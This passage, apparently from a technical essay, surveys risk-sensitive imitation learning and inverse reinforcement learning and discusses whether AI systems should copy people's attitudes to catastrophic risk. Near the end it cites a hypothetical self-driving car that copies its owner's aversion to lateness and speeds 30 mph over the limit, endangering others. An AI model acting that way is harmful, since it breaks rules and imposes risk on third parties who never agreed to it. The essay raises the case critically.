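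For example, suppose traffic delays the first half of a trip by 0 or 100 minutes with equal probability. For the second half, the driver can take a main road, where the delay is always 50 minutes, or a back road, where it is 0 or 100 minutes with equal probability. The demonstrator takes the back road only if the first half had no delay, so the total delay never exceeds 150 minutes. An imitator that ignores the first half and picks either road with equal probability uses each road as often as the demonstrator and has the same average delay of 100 minutes, but it is delayed by 200 minutes on one trip in eight.

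Small differences in occupancy can also produce large differences in the tail. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019) prove in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that if two occupancy measures differ by up to δ, their CVaRs can differ by δ/α or more. At α = 0.05, that is at least 20 times δ.

### Adding the tail to adversarial imitation

The first attempts to fix this built on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns to make this harder. If training succeeds, the policy's occupancy measure matches the demonstrator's.

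Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found that GAIL's policies often had heavier tails than the demonstrators they copied. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), minimises a sum of two terms:

GAIL objective + w × CVaR_α(total cost)

The learner doesn't have access to the true costs, so it uses costs based on the discriminator's output. The designer sets α, which was 0.1 in the experiments, and the weight w, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 depending on the task. RAIL reduces the tail regardless of the demonstrator's attitude to risk, so its extra caution comes from the designer.

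Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five simulated robots, with trained neural networks as the demonstrators. RAIL had a lower CVaR than GAIL on all five. For a humanoid robot, RAIL's CVaR was −4,640, compared with −1,299 for GAIL and −4,591 for the demonstrator. (These are rewards converted to costs, so lower is better.) On three of the five tasks, RAIL's CVaR was also lower than the demonstrator's. That helps a designer who wants a safe robot, but RAIL didn't reproduce the demonstrator's tail risk.

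These figures are rough because Santara and colleagues estimated each one from 50 runs, so the worst 10% contained only five. On a walking task, even GAIL had a lower CVaR than the demonstrator, which contradicts the general pattern and may be partly chance.

Lacotte and colleagues wanted the demonstrator to set the limit on tail risk. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL, looks for the policy that solves

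minimise E[C_policy] subject to CVaR_α(C_policy) ≤ CVaR_α(C_demonstrator)

where C is the total cost of a trip. The copy that sometimes pays 200 would fail this test at α = 0.05. Since the true costs are unknown, the learner compares the policy with the demonstrator under the cost function that makes the policy look worst.

The designer still chooses α, which defines the tail, but the demonstrator determines how much tail risk is acceptable, so a reckless demonstrator sets a loose limit. The algorithm also needs a weight λ to combine the mean and the CVaR into one objective, mean + λ × CVaR, and it picks λ from a short list. According to Lacotte and colleagues, RAIL ignores the demonstrator's risk because it compares the policy's mean and CVaR with the demonstrator's mean alone.

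They tested both methods on four simulated tasks, to which they added randomness. In CartPole, for instance, the policy balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In their version, a push in one of the two directions had a 20% chance of coming out anywhere from 0 to 8 times as strong as intended. Here is the CVaR at α = 0.3, with 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs:

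| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL did best on every task, but its interval overlaps RAIL's on all except CartPole, and it never reached the demonstrator's level. Its advantage is clearer when Lacotte and colleagues average only the ten best of the last 100 policies from each training run, but picking those policies requires the true costs, which the learner doesn't have. Only the CartPole and Pendulum demonstrators were risk-averse. The other two had learned to minimise average cost, so those tasks don't test whether the method can copy caution.

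The results also cast some doubt on those of Santara and colleagues. Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code but did not find such poor tails. Before running RAIL, they also corrected what looked like an error in one of its formulas.

### Copying the whole distribution

A learned policy can match a demonstrator's mean loss and CVaR at one level and still have much larger losses in the worst cases. Suppose the demonstrator has a loss of 100 on 30% of trips, the learned policy has a loss of 1,000 on 3% of trips, and neither has a loss on the rest. Both have a mean loss of 30 and a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.3. Over the worst 1% of trips, though, the average loss is 100 for the demonstrator and 1,000 for the learned policy.

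Lazzati and Metelli (2025) therefore match the whole distribution of the total in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the demonstrator always gets 10, while the copy gets 0 with probability 95% and 200 with probability 5%. Then 95% of the probability has to move by 10 and 5% by 190, so the distance is 9.5 + 9.5 = 19.

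If the distance between the copy's and the demonstrator's loss distributions is ε, their averages differ by at most ε and their CVaRs by at most ε/α. The CVaR bound is weak for rare events, where α is small. Suppose the demonstrator always loses 10, and the copy does too, except for a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,010. The distance is only 1, but CVaR at α = 0.001 is 1,010 for the copy and 10 for the demonstrator. Matching the demonstrator means the designer no longer has to choose α, but even a close match doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

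A stricter measure of mismatch would be much harder to satisfy. Under total variation distance, which ignores how far apart two costs are, Lazzati and Metelli construct problems in which the number of demonstrations required grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows the costs and the transition probabilities.

Their method also has to keep track of past costs. In the two-road example, no policy that ignores the first half of the trip can reproduce the demonstrator's distribution. RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL produce policies that depend only on the current state, so they could not copy this driver unless the state included the running total of costs. Lazzati and Metelli add that total to the state, rounded as in their work on utility curves. They prove that for any demonstrator, some policy of this kind matches the distribution exactly if the total is not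 rounded.

They give two algorithms, both of which need the costs as input. RS-BC counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state at each running total of cost, and copies those frequencies. RS-KT also needs the transition probabilities. It estimates the distribution of total costs from the demonstrations, then solves a linear program for the policy that comes closest to it. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

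In 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps, 10,000 demonstrations reduced the average Wasserstein distance to 0.005 with RS-BC and 0.011 with RS-KT. Two standard imitation algorithms stopped improving at about 0.07 because they ignored past costs. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC did no better than ordinary copying, even with 10,000 demonstrations. RS-KT's estimate of the distribution was off by only 0.008, so the error of its policy is at most about 0.016 if the rounding is fine enough. When the demonstrator ignored past costs, ordinary copying was the most accurate. All the demonstrators were randomly generated policies, so the experiments didn't test how well the method copies people.

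Return-distribution matching learns how cautious to be entirely from the demonstrator, but it copies results instead of preferences, including the effects of the demonstrator's mistakes. If a new road made every trip cheaper, the algorithm would not favour it, because costs below the demonstrator's also count as a mismatch. An inferred risk measure could be used to rank the new road as better.

When the costs are unknown, Lazzati and Metelli propose matching the distribution under every possible cost function. They show that the number of demonstrations required stays manageable if the learner knows the transition probabilities, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy.

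### Learning costs that vary by chance

The methods so far treat the cost of an action in a given state as fixed. In practice, squeezing past a parked lorry may do no damage one day and break a wing mirror the next. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer a probability distribution for the cost of each action in each state.

Ordinary IRL looks for costs under which the demonstrator does at least as well as the learner on average. Wu and colleagues replace this with first-order stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every amount x, it has at least as high a chance of costing x or less. Anyone who prefers lower costs will then prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk. The learner adjusts its cost distributions to reduce the violation of this condition:

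violation = ∫ max(F_learner(x) − F_demonstrator(x), 0) dx

F(x) is the chance that the total cost is at most x. In the opening example, the copy's total cost has a 95% chance of being below 10, while the demonstrator's has none. The violation is therefore 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, but a method that compared averages would miss it because the averages are equal.

The learner alternates between updating the costs in this way and improving its policy under them. Improving the policy requires a risk measure, which the designer has to choose. Wu and colleagues use CVaR at α = 0.05 unless they state otherwise, and leave learning the measure from demonstrations to future work. The method thus infers how variable the costs are but not how much the demonstrator dislikes variability.

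In the first test, a risk-averse agent on a small grid can go to either of two goals, one of which gives a random reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the more reliable goal in nine out of ten demonstrations. From these, the method recovered both goals and the variability of the random one, whereas Bayesian IRL missed the variability. But an agent might also avoid a goal because its average reward is low. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the random reward is worth about the same as a guaranteed reward of −1.06. The learner uses the preset risk measure to help choose between these explanations, so the inferred variability depends on a setting that the designer supplied.

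Wu and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards. They represented the behaviour as sequences of ten recurring actions, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred rewards from 159 of these sequences. They compared the inferred rewards with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward, taken while the mice moved. The average inferred reward correlated with the average dopamine level at about 0.3, higher than when they inferred fixed rewards. The inferred distributions also resembled the dopamine distributions more closely than those from Bayesian IRL.

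A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The best version used a skewed family of distributions. The researchers had chosen that family because earlier work had found skewed dopamine signals, so part of the resemblance came from that choice. The comparison is evidence that behaviour contains some information about reward signals, but it doesn't measure how risk-averse the mice were.

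The largest tests used simulated robots with occasional penalties. For example, HalfCheetah, a running robot, had a 10% chance of a penalty of 70 at each step when it went too fast. The learner saw ten demonstrations from a policy trained with CVaR. The learner's average cost was −3,469, close to the demonstrator's −3,540 and better than the −2,828 of a policy that copied actions directly. The results for two other robots were similar. These averages give little information about the tail, but for HalfCheetah, Wu and colleagues also compared the full distributions over 200 runs and found a close match.

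They then varied the risk measure on the same task. CVaR at α = 0.05 gave an average cost of −3,540, slightly better than the −3,469 in the main comparison, and CVaR at α = 0.9, which is nearly risk-neutral, gave −2,851. A strongly risk-seeking measure did much worse, at −445. The method works with a measure roughly like the demonstrator's, but not with one far from it. A designer who doesn't know how cautious the demonstrator is would have difficulty choosing a measure, because calculating these scores requires the true costs.

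### When the learner doesn't know what the person wants

Every method so far deals with outcome risk (aleatoric uncertainty), the chance that an action turns out badly. A learner also faces epistemic uncertainty about the reward, because several reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. A demonstrator who knows what they want doesn't have this uncertainty, so their behaviour can't show a learner how to handle it.

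Suppose a risk-neutral person teaches a robot to carry drinks across a room. The robot later has to work in a room with a rug, and none of the demonstrations included one. If it crosses the rug, it has a 2% chance of spilling a drink. It assigns a 90% probability to the rug being ordinary to its owner, in which case a spill has a penalty of 50, and a 10% probability to the rug being precious, in which case a spill has a penalty of 2,000. Going round the rug has a penalty of 6.

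| Option | Expected cost if the rug is ordinary | Expected cost if the rug is precious | Average | CVaR over the two possibilities, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug | 1 | 40 | 4.9 | 40 |
| Go round | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The spill is an outcome risk, and the robot handles it as its owner would, by averaging, which gives expected costs of 0.02 × 50 = 1 and 0.02 × 2,000 = 40. If going round cost 3, the robot should go round even without extra caution, because crossing has an average expected cost of 4.9. A robot that used only its most likely guess would cross. So a robot may need to avoid the rug even for a risk-neutral owner who probably wouldn't mind it crossing.

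With a detour that costs 6, the average favours crossing, and going round requires a decision to guard against the worse possibility. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, turn this decision into a setting. Their method, BROIL, takes a sample of cost functions that fit the demonstrations, usually from Bayesian IRL, and minimises

λ × E_R[J_R(π)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[J_R(π)]

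J_R(π) is the expected cost of policy π if R is the true cost function. The average and the CVaR are both taken over the candidates for R, not over the outcomes of a trip. In the example, the robot goes round if the CVaR gets more than about 3% of the weight.

Here the designer or user chooses the level of caution. Brown and colleagues say they don't try to match the demonstrator's risk sensitivity, and that the policy may be safer than the demonstrations. They argue the setting should depend on the application. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. If the setting gives too much weight to the worst outcomes, the car will never merge onto a busy motorway.

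If the states and actions are discrete and the learner knows the transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy. Brown and colleagues report that BROIL performed better on average and was more robust than earlier risk-neutral and risk-sensitive methods. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous problems with unknown transition probabilities by improving the policy in small steps.

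Another version of BROIL measures how much worse the policy does than the demonstrator under each candidate cost function. Copying the demonstrator exactly scores zero under every candidate, so the best policy scores zero or better. Either version can protect only against candidates in the sample. A cost function with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from about 90% of samples of 100 independent draws.

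*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies similar reasoning to a cost function that a person has written. People write such functions with particular environments in mind, and the method treats the written function as evidence about the true costs. A candidate cost function is more likely to be correct if a robot following the written function in those environments would incur low costs under the candidate. A function written for rooms without rugs gives no evidence about rugs, so the robot remains uncertain about them.

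Brown and colleagues group inverse reward design with methods that plan for the worst candidate reward function, which they consider too conservative. For example, a robot using such a method might avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. In the rug example, a worst-case planner would go round the rug even if the detour carried a penalty of 39.

Asking the owner a question can remove the robot's uncertainty about the reward, but not outcome risk such as the 2% chance of a spill. If the owner says which kind of rug it is, the robot crosses an ordinary one at a cost of 1 and goes round a precious one at a cost of 6. The average cost is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 instead of 4.9, so even a risk-neutral robot should ask if the question costs less than 3.4.

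The two kinds of caution can add up unintentionally. Bayesian IRL usually assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator, so if a driver keeps a wide gap out of risk aversion, it would overestimate the penalty the driver assigns to a crash. BROIL then gives extra weight to the candidate reward functions under which its policy does worst, which may be those with the most inflated crash penalties. The car could end up more cautious than either the driver or the designer wanted. To avoid this, the learner would have to model the driver's risk attitude when it infers the penalties. Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to combine the two approaches.

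### What comes from the demonstrator and what from the designer

| Method | What the learner infers or copies | What the designer sets | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with an inferred risk measure (Singh and colleagues) | Costs and risk envelope | Cost features and the directions of the envelope's sides | Nothing for long plans; correct predictions in the limit for single decisions with known costs |
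| RAIL (Santara and colleagues) | Average behaviour | CVaR level and its weight | Nothing about the tail |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL (Lacotte and colleagues) | Average behaviour and a limit on CVaR | CVaR level and a list of weights | CVaR no worse than the demonstrator's if training solves the problem exactly |
| Return-distribution matching (Lazzati and Metelli) | The whole distribution of total cost | The costs and the rounding unit | With enough demonstrations, a Wasserstein distance of at most ε and a CVaR gap of at most ε/α, with high probability |
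| Distributional IRL (Wu and colleagues) | A distribution of costs for each action in each state | The risk measure and the prior | Under technical assumptions, training approaches a point where small changes no longer help; the inferred costs may not be the true ones |
| BROIL (Brown and colleagues) | A probability distribution over cost functions | CVaR level and its weight | The best policy for the sampled cost functions, in discrete problems with known transition probabilities |
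| Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Which true costs are plausible, given a written cost function | The written cost function and the rule for planning under uncertainty | Protection only against the candidates it considers |

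## Whether caution toward undemonstrated catastrophes can be learned

BROIL and several other methods leave the level of caution to the designer. Learning it from people is hardest for catastrophes, such as the one-in-a-million loss in the earlier example. Suppose that loss is a tunnel fire with a value of 1,000,000, so the expected loss is 1. A car can avoid the tunnel by taking a longer road over the mountain. It has observed its owner only while following other cars, and must now decide how long a detour to accept to avoid the risk of fire.

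### What people reveal without a disaster

The learner can infer caution about fires by watching people accept or refuse the risk of one, even if no fire ever occurs. If a driver who knows the odds takes a detour that costs 3 but not one that costs 4, the driver values the risk of a fire at between 3 and 4. People often make similar choices, such as insuring a house that never burns down or leaving a wide gap behind a car that never brakes. A trip through the tunnel without a fire is also evidence. If a driver with a coherent risk measure uses the tunnel when the detour costs 5, no distribution in the driver's envelope can give a fire a probability above five in a million.

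When there is no such choice on record, the learner could estimate the driver's attitude from moderate hazards and apply it to the fire. This works only if people have something like a general attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews some evidence that they do. Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks. The answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's risk attitudes. This supports the idea that attitudes carry over to some extent from one kind of risk to another. However, a factor that separates cautious people from bold ones doesn't show how much either group would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million fire.

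### Listed outcomes and missing ones

The pruning method starts with every probability distribution over a list of outcomes and discards those that the demonstrations contradict. In the earlier two-outcome example, a gap of 2 limited the probability of braking to 50%. If the list also includes a fire, with a cost of 1,000,000 at every gap, a driver who was certain of a fire would be indifferent between all gaps, so a gap of 2 is consistent with that certainty. The highest expected cost among the consistent distributions is then 1,000,000. No distribution has a higher one, so the learner discards nothing, and the gap no longer limits the probability of braking.

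A car that planned with this envelope would accept any detour that cost less than 1,000,000. Singh and colleagues accurately call the pruned estimate a "conservative outer approximation", but here all of the conservatism comes from the starting set rather than the driver. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover this example, because it requires the cost to curve with the action under every outcome. Adding a slight curve doesn't help much. If the fire costs 1,000,000 + u², where u is the gap, a gap of 2 still allows a fire probability of about 50%.

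The maximum-likelihood version fails differently, because fear of a fire and carelessness about gaps can produce the same choices of gap. Suppose the driver's envelope allows a fire to have a probability of up to 90% and leaves the relative odds of the other outcomes unchanged. The worst case then always includes a 90% chance of a fire, which shrinks the differences between gaps to a tenth of their size. With noise of σ = 1, this driver behaves exactly like one who ignores fires and has σ = 10. The estimate therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about σ.

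If the fire isn't on the list, every distribution in the envelope gives it a weight of zero, and the car would use the tunnel to save a second. Adding the fire to the list therefore takes the car from ignoring it to accepting almost any delay to avoid it. A catch-all entry such as "something else goes badly wrong" doesn't solve this. The designer would have to decide how bad that outcome would be under each action, and the entry could have a weight of up to 100% until a demonstration constrained it, as a trip through the tunnel would constrain the weight of a fire.

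### From moderate losses to catastrophic ones

A learner with no tunnel data could instead fit a model to the wide gap and extrapolate. The six models below all value following closely at between 2.1 and 3.1, so each fits a driver who pays 2 for the gap. They disagree about the tunnel:

| Model | Most the driver would pay to avoid the tunnel |
|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Distortion measure, h(t) = 1 − (1 − t)³ | 3 |
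| Power curve, k = 1.2 | 10 |
| Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's figures | About 20 |
| Mean-variance, b = 0.011 | About 11,000 |
| Exponential curve, β = 0.02 | About 999,300 |

The last row is an example of a general problem with expected utility, which Rabin (2000) set out as a calibration theorem in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If this person maximises expected utility and is risk-averse throughout, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

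A rough version of the proof needs only a few steps:

1. The person refuses the first bet, so gaining $110 is worth no more to them than avoiding a loss of $100. An average dollar of the gain is therefore worth at most 10/11 of an average dollar of the loss.
2. The two amounts together span $210. Since the refusal holds at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least one eleventh with every $210 gained.
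3. These decreases compound. Even an infinite gain is worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 times the value of a dollar today.
4. In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least 10% with every $210 lost. A loss of $1,680, which is eight such steps, is at least 2,400 times as bad as losing a dollar today.

The loss of $1,680 therefore outweighs any possible gain. Rabin's tighter calculation brings the figure down to $1,000.

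A learner that fits an exponential curve automatically satisfies Rabin's premise, because past gains and losses don't affect the choices of a driver with that curve. But critics have questioned this premise. Schechter (2006), in a paper also titled *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes Cox and Sadiraj's argument that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. If people judge each gain or loss separately, instead of adding it to everything they own, one refusal is evidence about the curve near zero but not about other starting points.

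Most IRL models are closer to the second kind, because they apply the curve to the total loss from a single trip. They avoid the absurd conclusion but reveal little about large losses. Lazzati and Metelli define the utility curve only up to the largest total the task allows, which was 150 in the roadworks example. Suppose the designer extends the curve to 1,000,000 to cover a fire. Because the curve never falls, the fire is at least as bad as a loss of 150, and a limit of 2 on the slope makes it at most about 2,000,000. At odds of one in a million, the fire then adds between 0.00015 and 2 to the expected badness of the tunnel. Even this range doesn't come from the driver, because the designer chose the limit of 2.

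Coherent risk measures escape Rabin's theorem because they satisfy positive homogeneity, under which caution grows only in proportion to the loss. Someone who uses CVaR at α = 0.95 refuses to risk $100 on an even chance of winning $110 but accepts if the prize is $112. The same person would risk $1 million on an even chance of winning $1.12 million. Hardly anyone with $1 million in savings would do that, so the axiom seems to require too little caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 1980 field study by Binswanger, who offered farmers in India lotteries with payoffs that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all of the farmers were somewhat risk-averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose. If people's caution keeps rising like this up to catastrophic losses, a coherent measure fitted to small losses will allow too much risk.

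A lower α makes the person more cautious about large losses, but also far too cautious about small ones. At α = 0.4, the driver in the table would refuse to risk $1 on an even bet, whatever the prize, because the worst 40% of outcomes are all losses.

Giving up expected utility doesn't solve the problem either. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general. With CVaR, a similar difficulty appears when a person already bears other risks. Suppose the person with α = 0.95 also faces an unrelated bill that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. The bet on $110 then hardly affects the overall spread and lowers the person's CVaR by about $4.40, so they accept it. Someone who still refuses would need an α below about 0.11, and without the bill that person would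 refuse to risk $1 for any prize. Most people bear other risks, so a learner that ignores them and fits CVaR to refusals of small bets may greatly underestimate how cautious the person would have to be to refuse.

### Rare events that people read about and rare events they live with

People's caution about rare events also depends on how they learned the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of options. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could sample outcomes from each for as long as they liked before making one choice for real money.

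In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people choose as if they overweight rare events they read about and underweight those they know from experience. The choices show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. In the problem above, the certain loss is preferable if the 10% chance gets a weight above 9.4%, so a small change in the weight can reverse the choice.

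Much of the underweighting came from small samples. The students typically drew about seven times from each option, and someone who draws seven times will miss a 10% event nearly half the time. 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than expected. In a problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of 25 students never saw the prize. When the rare outcome was good, 23% of the students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that offered it, compared with 58% of the rest. To that extent, the students had mistaken beliefs about the odds, not an unusual attitude to risk.

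Later research supports the existence of a gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) reports systematic differences between choices based on description and choices based on experience. Its data, released as a *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018), come from 28 publications. The causes are less settled. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) proposes that the two groups differ in what they know as well as in how they learned it, because people who have seen only a sample cannot be as sure which option is better on average as people who read the probabilities.

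Demonstrations mostly record decisions from experience. A driver who has used the tunnel 10,000 times has a 99% chance of never having seen a fire, and may use it even when the detour costs only 0.1. A pruning learner would then cap the probability it assigns to a fire at one in ten million, a tenth of the true figure. The resulting car would be less cautious about fires than a risk-neutral car with accurate statistics. The same driver might pay 20 to avoid the one-in-a-million chance if a researcher described it, like the prospect-theory driver in the table. In this example, the two measurements of the driver's caution differ by a factor of 200.

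Stated choices are better suited to catastrophes because nobody can learn a one-in-a-million probability by sampling. But researchers can only ask about catastrophes hypothetically, and Clatterbuck and colleagues are critical of hypothetical lotteries. In their review, risk parameters estimated this way depended too much on payoff size, probability level and context. They prefer broad questions about a person's willingness to take risks, which give more stable answers. These could help a developer sort owners into cautious and bold, but they don't give the planner a number to use in the tunnel.

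### Should a machine copy the attitude?

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI system that acts for someone. A proxy represents its user and should take risks as the user would, while a tool should produce good results and can treat risk however its developer decides. A self-driving car could reasonably have either role.

Those who favour the second role can argue that human risk attitudes contain errors. Defenders of expected utility hold that weighting probabilities violates the axioms of rational choice and leaves people worse off in the long run. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750. Many people would decline to take it once but would accept it 100 times. The average gain is $125 per bet, and 100 bets have about a 7% chance of an overall loss. The same reasoning applies to the thousands of minor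 decisions a car makes.

Catastrophes don't average out in the same way. Over 10,000 trips through the tunnel, the owner has about a 1% chance of a fire, and no later trips can make up for one. The long-run argument for risk neutrality is therefore weakest for the largest losses. A defender of expected utility can answer that the finality of death belongs in the disutility of a fire and is no reason to inflate the fire's probability. This answer is consistent, but someone must then set that disutility, which can't be learned from demonstrations in ordinary traffic.

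The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the view that risk-weighting is a mistake. In her theory, a person values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. In the tunnel, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000,000, and the driver has a 0.999999 chance of avoiding it. If r(p) = p³, avoiding the fire gets a weight of 0.999997, which leaves a weighted loss of 3. This calculation is the same as the distortion measure in the table, except that Buchak applies the weights to utilities.

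Buchak argues that two people can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is and still reasonably disagree about strategy. In a passage that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, she describes people who think securing something of moderate value serves their aims better than making something of very high value merely possible. Better statistics would not change these people's minds, because they have not misjudged the odds.

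This is a good defence of a stable attitude that people would endorse on reflection. It doesn't extend to a driver who weights a fire differently after reading the odds than after years of safe trips. It also doesn't help with extrapolation, because the wide gap gives some evidence about r at a probability of 0.99, but the tunnel choice depends on r between 0.99 and 1, where the driver's choices in traffic provide no evidence.

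Whether a machine should defer to people's attitude to risk also depends on why they have it. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's savings on a reckless bet and wins. If the client valued caution only as a way to get money, the client seems to have lost nothing. If the client also cared about the risk itself, the adviser did some harm even though the bet paid off. They suggest the first view favours letting the system use a different attitude, while the second favours deference. When catastrophes are possible, good results do little to justify the system's choice, because reckless and careful policies can produce the same results for years.

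Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, we choose as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. A single policy often has to serve many people, and she extends the rule to groups by deferring to the most cautious reasonable member. She compares this to driving a carpool with broken seat belts in the back. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off, but doesn't need it to repair the belts first and arrive late.

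Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that the rule counts exposure to losses but not missed opportunities, and that treating exposure to losses as more important is already risk-averse. The rule can also be expensive. Suppose 90 owners would pay up to 1 to avoid the tunnel and 10 would pay up to 4. If the detour costs 3, the rule sends everyone over the mountain, leaving the 10 cautious owners better off by 1 each and the other 90 worse off by 2 each.

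A fire would also harm people in other cars, who never agreed to the owner's attitude to risk. Even a cautious owner can endanger them. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a self-driving car that copies its user's strong aversion to being late and becomes reckless about safety. The car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time.

### A learned attitude with a fixed limit

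Clatterbuck and colleagues describe several designs that fall between complete deference to the user's attitude to risk and a single attitude fixed by the developer. In "deference with guardrails", the system copies the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable. Other systems would start from a default that the user can partly adjust, offer a menu of fixed attitudes, or become more cautious when the stakes are high. Investment firms already use such menus. One menu that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce offers portfolios with 30%, 60% or 80% in stocks, whose largest historical losses were 14%, 32% and 44%. Clients can choose among these, but the menu has no portfolio entirely in stocks.

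A similar division for the car would be:

minimise ρ(ordinary costs) subject to P(catastrophe) ≤ ε

Here ρ is the risk measure learned from the owner, and ε is the designer's limit on catastrophes. The owner's demonstrations contain plenty of delays and near misses, so they can determine how the car treats such events. The limit on catastrophes doesn't depend on extrapolating from the demonstrations.

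The limit is hard to set well. Even a limit of one in a million per trip would allow about one fire a day on average across a million cars that each make one trip a day. If all the cars rely on the same wrong estimate of the odds, they will break the limit together.

A strict limit also rules out trade-offs that most people would accept. With ε at one in ten million, the car would refuse the tunnel even if a passenger urgently needed a hospital. If the mountain road had a two-in-ten-million chance of a fatal landslide, the limit would rule out both routes, and the designer would need another rule for choosing between them. The designer also has to decide how large a loss counts as a catastrophe. If the threshold is 100,000, the car weighs a loss of 99,999 against the loss from a detour but won't consider any trade-off for a slightly larger one.

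A less rigid design would multiply the probability of each catastrophe by a factor. With a factor of 20, the car would pay up to 20 to avoid the tunnel but would still use it in an emergency, and it could compare two routes that both carried some risk. The designer could set a minimum factor and let the owner's choices raise the factor above that minimum. An owner who regularly paid 30 to avoid the tunnel could then have a more cautious car, but one who had grown used to the tunnel couldn't lower the factor below the minimum.

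With the pruning method, the learner also has to check whether any choice has tested the outcome, and use the designer's factor if none has. Otherwise it would mistake the lack of a test for a sign that the owner wanted the highest possible factor. Neither the factor nor the strict limit protects against a catastrophe that is missing from the list.

The minimum still depends on somebody's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect developers' attitudes to influence such choices, and think it plausible that those attitudes should, since developers share responsibility for what their systems do. They also worry that a few companies, with little democratic oversight, could end up making decisions that millions of people used to make for themselves. This matters little for delays and scratched bumpers, because the owner can override the default or buy another car. Other people in the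 tunnel can do neither, which is a reason for a public authority to set the minimum for fires.
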